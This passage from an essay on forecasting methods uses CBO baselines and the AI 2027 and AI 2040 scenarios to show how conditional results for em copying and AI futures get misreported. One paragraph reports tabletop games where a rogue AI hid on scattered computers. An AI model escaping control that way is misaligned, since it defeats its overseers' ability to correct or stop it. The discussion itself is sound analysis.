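Others defended RCP8.5 because cumulative emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. That supports using it over a few decades, when the pathways have barely separated, but much less so for 2100. An em modeller who calls low regulation "the baseline" likewise risks suggesting that it is likely. "No cap on copying" is a better name because it only describes the assumption.

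The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses a deliberately unrealistic baseline as a benchmark for new bills. The baseline generally assumes that current tax and spending laws stay in force, including any expiry dates. One exception is Social Security, for which it includes full benefits even after the programme's trust funds run out, when the law would no longer allow full payment.

In August 2012, large tax cuts were about to expire and automatic spending cuts were about to begin. The Congressional Budget Office projected that if both happened, federal debt would fall to 58% of GDP by 2022. It also published an alternative projection in which Congress prevented most of these changes and debt rose to 90%. Anyone who read only the first projection would have thought the debt was coming under control. The following January, Congress made most of the tax cuts permanent.

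A current-law baseline for ems would have no cap on copying, since no country has passed one. A modeller who uses this baseline should also follow the CBO and publish a second scenario, especially when nearly everyone expects the law to change.

### How reports go wrong

The most common failure is quoting a result without its condition. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* lays out "a concrete possible future". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a report "predicting dire outcomes" and doesn't mention that it has two endings. The description is defensible, because one ending leads to extinction and the other to a dangerous concentration of power, but readers can't tell from it that the outcome depends on a choice.

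Forecast dates can also be reported without their conditions. The group's 2026 timeline forecasts are conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. 80,000 Hours gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, but doesn't specify whether that date already allows for a slowdown. A reader who guesses wrong could count the chance of regulation twice or not at all.

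A reader can check for this failure by looking for an "if" in the sentence that contains the number. CFG lists the assumptions behind each of its scenarios in a separate box, which is good practice, but a journalist who quotes the story will leave out the box. The condition is much harder to drop when it is in the same sentence as the number, as in "If nobody caps em copying, there is a 70% chance of subsistence wages."

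Another failure is to work out one regime in detail and only sketch the others. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives Plan A a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements. The other plans get short scenarios, and one of the report's authors said in a discussion that he made these less detailed and ended them ambiguously. People tend to find a detailed story more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. *AI 2040* does tell readers that its most detailed plan is one its authors consider unlikely. Hanson's readers will find it harder to correct for this, because they have a whole book on unregulated ems and a few pages on the alternatives.

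Each regime needs the same outputs, though not the same number of pages. If the modeller reports wages, population and growth under competition, she should be able to report them under a cap too. An empty cell in the results table shows where she hasn't run the model.

Mixed cases are easy to leave out because they have no simple story. In about four of the AI Futures Project's games, the world ended up in a combination nobody had planned. Most countries had shut down their data centres and were rebuilding AI slowly under an agreement, America or China (or both) had a small secret project, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered computers. Each game ran out of time before the players could find out which of the three would prevail.

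Leaving out such cases changes the combined figures. If the two modellers in the wage example drop the mixed regime and divide its 30% among the other regimes in proportion to their probabilities, the first modeller's combined figure rises from 45% to 51% and the second's falls from about 26% to 24%. They now seem to disagree by 28 points, up from about 20, and none of the increase comes from their beliefs about ems. A reader can spot the omission when a report has only two regimes and their probabilities add up to 100%.

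The last failure is harder to prevent, because a forecast can change which regime comes about. In 2012 the CBO warned that the tax increases and spending cuts in its baseline would probably cause a recession, which gave Congress a reason to cancel them. The recession didn't come, but that doesn't show the warning was mistaken. Forecasts can also make the outcome they predict more likely. If governments read that em copying is certain to escape control, each has more reason to start before its rivals.

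Suppose the first modeller's 45% forecast alarms enough governments that they negotiate a cap, and she comes to share the second modeller's regime probabilities. Her combined figure drops to about 26%, but the 70%, 30% and 5% for the separate regimes stay the same, because they never depended on how governments would respond to the forecast. She should state whether her regime probabilities allow for the effect of publishing them. This hardly matters for an obscure paper, but it might for *AI 2027*, which had millions of readers, including the American vice president.

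### Whether conditional forecasts avoid the question

A critic could say that reporting results separately for each regime lets the modeller avoid the hard part, which is predicting which regime will hold. It is easy to say that wages will fall if nothing stops them and stay up if something does, but someone deciding how much to save wants to know which will happen.

The criticism is correct if the modeller stops after the third step. If she gives only conditional results, readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, and the history of the IPCC scenarios suggests that they will use whatever weights are easiest. Her forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because only the results for the regime that actually occurs can be tested. The fourth step is therefore to give the probability of each regime as well.

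The person best qualified to estimate wages may not be the best judge of politics. An economist can work out what a thousand competing ems would earn and know little about treaties. If she reports her wage estimates separately from her regime probabilities, a scholar of international relations can replace the probabilities and keep the estimates. By contrast, Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives an overall estimate of how long advanced AI will take to spread through the economy. He says that regulation accounts for much of the probability he gives to a delay of more than three years. This is a reasonable way to state an overall opinion, and he is open about what went into it, but a reader who expects twice as much regulation can't tell how far to move the estimate.

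The reader may not need the regime probabilities either. In the earlier example, insurance that cost $5,000 and prevented a $100,000 loss was worth buying whenever the chance of a wage collapse was above 5%. The two modellers put that chance at 45% and about 26%, so she should buy it whichever of them is right. Even if she were certain of coordination, the chance would be 5% and she would break even. If the insurance cost $35,000, she should buy it on the first modeller's figures but not on the second's, so she would have to decide which regime she expects.
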